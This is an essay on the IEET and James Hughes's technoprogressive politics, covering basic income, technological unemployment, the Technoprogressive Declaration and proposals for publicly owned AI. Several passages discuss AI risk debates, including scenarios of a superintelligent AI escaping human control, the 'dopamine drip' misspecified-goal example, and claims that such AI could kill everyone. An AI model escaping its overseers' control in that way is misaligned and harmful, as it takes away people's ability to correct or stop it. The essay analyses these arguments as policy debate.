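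These proposals give doctors a surprising amount of control for a charter of self-determination. Medical supervision makes sense for magnetic stimulation, which can cause convulsions. It is harder to justify for a headset that only records, because the main risk is to privacy and doctors have no particular expertise in protecting it. The fourth proposal also fits awkwardly under a right to improve oneself, since potential victims would benefit most from a treatment for sexual predation. An offender who accepts treatment to get out of prison has consented only in a limited sense, and the association's general safeguards don't settle whether that should be enough.

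The IEET (2026) next announced a conference on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer. It scheduled the event for 5 and 6 June 2026 at the University of Massachusetts Boston, with the university's Applied Ethics Center as co-sponsor. The programme covered medical uses, military uses and regulation.

IEET's *The Philosophy of Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists the questions for discussion. Some concern linking brains to one another: whether consciousness could be spread across several of them, whether a group could think collectively, and what would then become of each member's sense of self. Another is whether direct access to information in the brain creates new dangers for privacy. The organisers also asked whether an implant that takes over some mental function would prevent its user from developing moral and intellectual virtues. The first commenter had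 put a similar question to Hughes in 2012, and by 2026 his institute had made it a conference topic.

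## The IEET on AI risk and political power

A year before the IEET was founded, Hughes (2003) argued in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future* that only a guaranteed basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, could secure growth, innovation and social welfare. His co-founder Nick Bostrom became famous for warning that an AI far more intelligent than people could escape their control and wipe them out. The institute addressed both concerns, but most of its proposals on AI have been about income and ownership.

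### The catastrophic risk programme

In the IEET's 2016 letter to supporters, Hughes recalled that hundreds of organisations were already working on nuclear proliferation, biosecurity and asteroids in the 2000s. He thought they were ignoring less likely future threats, including those from emerging technologies, and the catastrophic risk programme took these up.

Hughes's own contribution, *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008), was about how people think when the whole species is at stake. It began with Aaron Wildavsky's proposal that cultural outlooks such as egalitarianism and individualism shape which technological risks alarm people. Researchers had since found support for this, but mostly by studying ordinary risks such as handguns and radiation from mobile phones. Hughes thought catastrophic risks bring out deeper biases, which he traced to millennialism,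 the belief that the present world will soon give way to a perfect one, often after a disaster.

*Millennial Tendencies* finds the same patterns in secular hopes and fears about technology. These patterns can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a danger, or to become fatalistic about it. Someone who is sure that superintelligent machines will solve every problem, or that they will kill us whatever we do, sees no reason to regulate them. Hughes wanted to separate sober estimates of the dangers from these biases while keeping the energy that millennial movements generate. He did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary.

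The diagnosis is useful for checking one's own reasoning, but it can't show how dangerous AI is, because people can believe in a coming catastrophe for bad psychological reasons and still be right.

In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) contrasted two Enlightenment ideas. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill held that free individuals generally know their own interests better than anyone else does, while supporters of enlightened despotism preferred to trust a wise ruler. Hughes admitted that he too would be tempted by the despotism of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward. But he urged transhumanists to pursue a better world through liberal democracy.

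In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, published a plan that shows why this worried a social democrat. He proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on the answer. He wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own values, but voters and parliaments had no obvious part in the plan.

### Superintelligence and jobs in Notaro's time

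Notaro left no readily available article on AI risk. But in November 2012, his second month as managing director, the IEET's website published Richard Loosemore's "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", which started a long argument. Loosemore, an AI researcher, attacked a scenario that the psychologist Gary Marcus had mentioned in *The New Yorker*, in which a computer instructed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore objected that a machine clever enough to do this would also be clever enough to see that its designers had never wanted it.

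Loosemore's critics replied that understanding an intention is different from caring about it. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole, for example, usually knows what the legislature intended. Loosemore complained that they were answering a claim he hadn't made, and the dispute went on for years. His argument works for a machine whose designers have already made it care about what they meant, but nobody knows how to guarantee that.

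The institute gave much more space to unemployment. Its journal published a special issue on the subject in February 2014, also during Notaro's term. Hughes (2014) introduced the issue by asking how people would eat if robots took most of their jobs, in *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*

In his own contribution, Hughes (2014) disputed the standard view that new technology creates at least as many jobs as it destroys. Economists had suggested that people are needed to build and service the machines, that cheaper goods increase demand, and that higher profits pay for new businesses that hire people. Hughes replied that automated industries need far fewer skilled workers than they displace, and that American companies had been spending their profits on more machines and on speculation instead of on wages. He also argued that lower pay would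 not save people's jobs if a robot could do the work for less than a person needs to live on.

He then went through the policies that might protect employment and found that each would at best delay the losses:

- Laws that require human workers raise prices. New Jersey, for example, bans self-service petrol.
- A shorter working week makes labour more expensive if pay stays the same, which encourages employers to automate. Hughes cited research finding that France's 35-hour week had reduced employment.
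- Public job schemes would lose support as machines became able to do government work too.
- Human enhancement would not keep most people ahead of computers, and the most enhanced workers would displace the others.

In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge proposed amplifying human intelligence to keep up with machines. Hughes, though a transhumanist, thought this would fail unless people merged with the machines completely.

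That left basic income, which Hughes acknowledged would be expensive. Combining Social Security, unemployment insurance and the other main American benefits into one payment would provide only about $5,000 for each adult. A livable income would require steep tax rises and public ownership of company shares, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund whose returns could go to citizens. He expected conservatives to join a campaign for basic income because it would shrink the welfare bureaucracy, but to leave it once they saw the cost.

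Hughes took the weak job market after 2008 as an early sign of technological unemployment, but by late 2019 the US unemployment rate had fallen to 3.5%, the lowest in half a century. He was more perceptive about which jobs were safe. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that about half of American jobs were at high risk of automation within two decades, but expected creative and social skills to protect the rest. Hughes doubted that they would, and programs can now write prose and make pictures on request.

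Some of the other contributors disagreed with Hughes's conclusions. Gary Marchant, Yvonne Stevens and James Hennessy thought a basic income would weaken social bonds and leave people without a purpose. Katarzyna Gajewska argued that governments couldn't afford one, because automation would shrink the incomes they tax. Riccardo Campa worried that companies would move abroad to escape redistribution, and proposed state ownership of banks and industry along with a period of economic isolation. Hughes could answer Gajewska by proposing that governments tax or own capital instead of taxing wages, but he would then have to address Campa's concern about companies leaving.

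### The Technoprogressive Declaration

Notaro was still managing director when the institute helped turn these ideas into a shared programme. Hughes (2014) published the *Technoprogressive Declaration* on 22 November, after a meeting at the Transvision conference in Paris. He had drafted it with Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists and members of the French Transhumanist Association. He did not list Notaro among the drafters.

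The declaration describes the world as "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and states that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy. It calls on futurists to ally with existing movements, including those for workers, reproductive rights, disability rights and drug law reform. It advocates much more public research into ageing, universal access to the resulting therapies, and rights for all persons, "human or not".

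The declaration mentions artificial intelligence once, as one of the technologies that "increasingly destroy more jobs than they create", and concludes that everyone should have a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education. A separate passage urges technoprogressives to work with movements against existential risks and to teach them about threats they don't yet take seriously. AI was presumably one of these threats, but the declaration doesn't name it, so people could have signed whether they feared a machine takeover or found the idea silly.

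The drafters differed about the politics of the Technoprogressive Declaration. Twyman, in IEET's *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, presented it in a spirit of transcending Left and Right where possible. Two years later Hughes wrote that efforts to get beyond Left and Right always end up in some ideological position.

### Why Hughes dropped catastrophic risk

By November 2016, eighteen months after Notaro left the post, Hughes wanted to drop catastrophic risk as a focus because, he wrote in his letter, other people were now doing the work. He credited Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute with putting AI risk on the international agenda and praised Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for its research on nuclear and other dangers. Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024, but the IEET did not return to catastrophic risk. Its *2024 Progress Report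 & 2025 Plans* (2024), published that June, named human enhancement and AI as the two areas of focus, and the AI programme was about the future of work.

A few paragraphs after praising these groups, Hughes recalled the institute's "critique of apocalyptic and anti-political AI risk work". The two passages are compatible if he objected to one way of thinking about AI risk and not to the whole field. He didn't say whose work he meant or explain the critique, but his earlier writing gives a fair idea of it. "Apocalyptic" fits the people described in his 2008 chapter, who swing between expecting salvation and expecting doom and neglect the ordinary work of reducing risk. "Anti-political" fits those in his 2010 essay, who hope that a wise machine, or the few people who build it, will govern so that everyone else doesn't have to.

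On this reading, the critique is that AI risk research leaves out power. A researcher can spend years working on how to make a machine obey without asking who will give it orders, who will own what it produces, or how the public could remove those people.

Hughes put job loss first because he considered it inevitable and already under way, whereas a machine takeover was still speculative. Governments already know how to tax and pay benefits. People who have never thought about superintelligence care about their wages, so unemployment gives technoprogressives a way into unions and political parties. Even so, he did not make basic income the institute's new focus in 2016, because that cause had also gone mainstream.

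### Would redistribution matter if nobody controlled the machines?

A basic income depends on the government being able to tax the machines' owners and on the owners being able to direct the machines. Hughes worried about taxing the owners, while people who fear superintelligence worry that the owners won't be able to direct the machines. If they are right, even a perfect tax system would be useless, because the machines would not be working for anyone who could pay the tax.

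An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explains the danger by comparing people to ants. People who build suburbs destroy ant colonies because the two species have different goals and the more intelligent one has more power to get its way. Sharing food more fairly inside the colony wouldn't help the ants.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since made the same argument in much stronger terms. According to a summary of their book on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, they believe that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. If they are right, it would make no difference whether a private or a publicly owned company built it.

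The reply doesn't require anything close to their certainty. A country can correct a bad distribution of AI's profits by electing a better government, but no election could reverse a permanent loss of control over AI. Even a modest chance of losing control is therefore a good reason to put control first. Hughes considers unemployment more certain, but to answer this argument he would also have to show that the chance of losing control is very small, and the labels "apocalyptic" and "anti-political" are not evidence of that.

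But putting control first still requires politics now, because stopping a rich company from building a machine it can't control takes laws, inspectors and probably treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence can still be prevented and hope to enlist the public in preventing it, so "anti-political" is now a poor description of them, whatever was true in 2010. Hughes is also right that control alone isn't enough, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could make its owner a dictator.

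### AI, fascism and public ownership

The institute's work came to focus more on the danger of AI being owned by the wrong people. Hughes had already noted in his 2016 letter that Peter Thiel, the transhumanist billionaire whose donations dominated futurist organisations, was supporting Donald Trump. On 30 June 2025 the IEET published a post called "Democracy in Danger", subtitled "The Creeping Entanglement of AI and Fascism".

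Hughes set out his alternative in IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which he wrote after the US election of November 2024. He wanted to combine redistributive social democracy, urgent attention to new technologies, and large public projects that would restore faith in government. He argued that companies had built large language models on the collective labour of billions of people, who therefore deserved a say in how the models work and a share of the profits. He considered the European Union's AI regulations a good start, but also wanted experiments with publicly owning the most powerful models or running them as public utilities.

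By May 2026 this had grown into the agenda of a talk that the IEET publicised, "Tech Oligarchs, AI Fascism, and the Prospect of a Technoprogressive Social Democracy". Hughes again proposed treating AI as a public utility, which usually means that a provider must serve everyone on fair terms, as a water company does. He also proposed universal basic compute, which would guarantee everyone access to computing power for AI, much as a basic income guarantees money. He defended algorithmic governance, which means using software for some of the work of government, arguing that algorithms are easier to fix than biased human institutions.

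A public utility might be safer than a private company, because it would have less reason to rush a product out to beat competitors. But rivalry between governments could create the same pressure, and public ownership wouldn't in itself make a model controllable. Universal basic compute would spread power more widely, but it would also give more people the means to misuse it.

Algorithmic governance is the riskiest of the three. Hughes had supported it for years, and in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (2018) he even claimed that nothing else could protect humanity from the accelerating threats of new technology. He has a point about bias, since an auditor can run a program on a thousand invented cases and compare the results, which nobody can do with judges. Fixing a biased program is harder than testing it. Engineers can't find the biased line in a large language model and delete it,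 and retraining may cause new errors.

Hughes's plan differs from the despotism he rejected in 2010 because it requires algorithms to be democratically accountable. They are accountable only if citizens can correct the software or switch it off, even when it is running the offices they would normally complain to. So Hughes needs the research on controlling AI at least as much as Yudkowsky does.

### Has the institute changed its mind about extinction?

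The institute now pays more attention to extinction than it did just after 2016, but shows little sign of considering it more likely. In the *Agenda*, Hughes named AI risk, alongside biological and nuclear weapons, as a reason for stronger transnational institutions. The 2014 declaration had already called for transnational cooperation against such threats. The *Agenda* also lists artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, among the "moonshot opportunities" for government science policy. Hughes would be unlikely to list it with projects like reversing ageing if he thought that building it would probably kill everyone.

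The May 2026 newsletter recommended a forum on "The Existential Threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had just held in Washington, and a London Futurists discussion about how to communicate such risks, with a speaker from the campaign group Pause AI. It also announced that Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits would record an episode of their podcast, *Prosthetic Gods*, on AI and existential risks before an audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 May. Hughes once associated this subject with people who avoid politics, but a socialist senator had now taken it up. The listings are signs of the institute's interest, but they don't show that it agrees with the speakers.

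Individual members go further. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), a post on his blog, dw2, David Wood called governing advanced AI an enormous challenge for humanity over the next few years. Wood helped draft the declaration and now sits on the IEET's board.

The institute's own programme is still mainly about distribution. The IEET's current statement of its ideology has a section on preparing for technological unemployment but none on AI and extinction. The institute and the London Futurists scheduled a free meeting in London, "The Technoprogressive Opportunity", for 19 and 20 September 2026 to work out a global policy agenda, and the announcement did not mention extinction.

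### Thomas's critique of transhumanist politics

In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) argues that transhumanists in general pay too little attention to power. He says they revere technology as an instrument and fail to consider the capitalist economy in which companies develop it. In his view, they often expect changes so radical that present social conditions seem irrelevant. Hughes had made a similar criticism of AI risk work, but Thomas applies it to Hughes's own movement.

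Thomas calls his book an immanent critique, meaning that he judges transhumanism by values its supporters claim to hold. He takes three values from the transhumanists Max More and Natasha Vita-More and says advanced capitalism would defeat each one. He argues that "data totalitarianism" undermines the continuous questioning of knowledge, "transcendent conformity" threatens plurality, and "systemic dehumanization" makes inclusivity unlikely. Pressure on surgeons to take modafinil is a small example of the threat to plurality.

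Thomas recognises that technoprogressives, most notably Hughes, take more account of society than libertarians do, but his general description of transhumanism does not always fit them. He writes that its central idea is that only technology can solve humanity's problems, whereas the 2014 declaration also insists on democracy. Hughes did not ignore capitalism either, since in 2014 he proposed taking wealth from the owners of capital through taxes and "expropriation". In 2016 he conceded that transhumanism was too limited to support a political project unless it drew on older political thought.

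Wood responded to a related attack in Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism*. He rejected "TESCREAL", an acronym that critics use to group transhumanism with several other movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, and compared it to the stereotype that all Scots are mean with money. His complaint about the label is reasonable, but it doesn't address the criticism from Thomas, who distinguishes the movement's factions and still finds that they share a habit of treating life as an engineering problem.

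Hughes is more vulnerable to that charge. He usually responds to a harmful technology by changing who owns it and giving more people access to it, which assumes that the technology will serve its new owners. A publicly owned AI with data on every citizen's habits would still be a powerful surveillance tool, and an elected government could misuse it or lose power to a government that would misuse it. Hughes's answer is "automated sousveillance", in which citizens use AI to watch the authorities. This could expose a corrupt official, but only if the courts and the press were still free to act on what citizens found.
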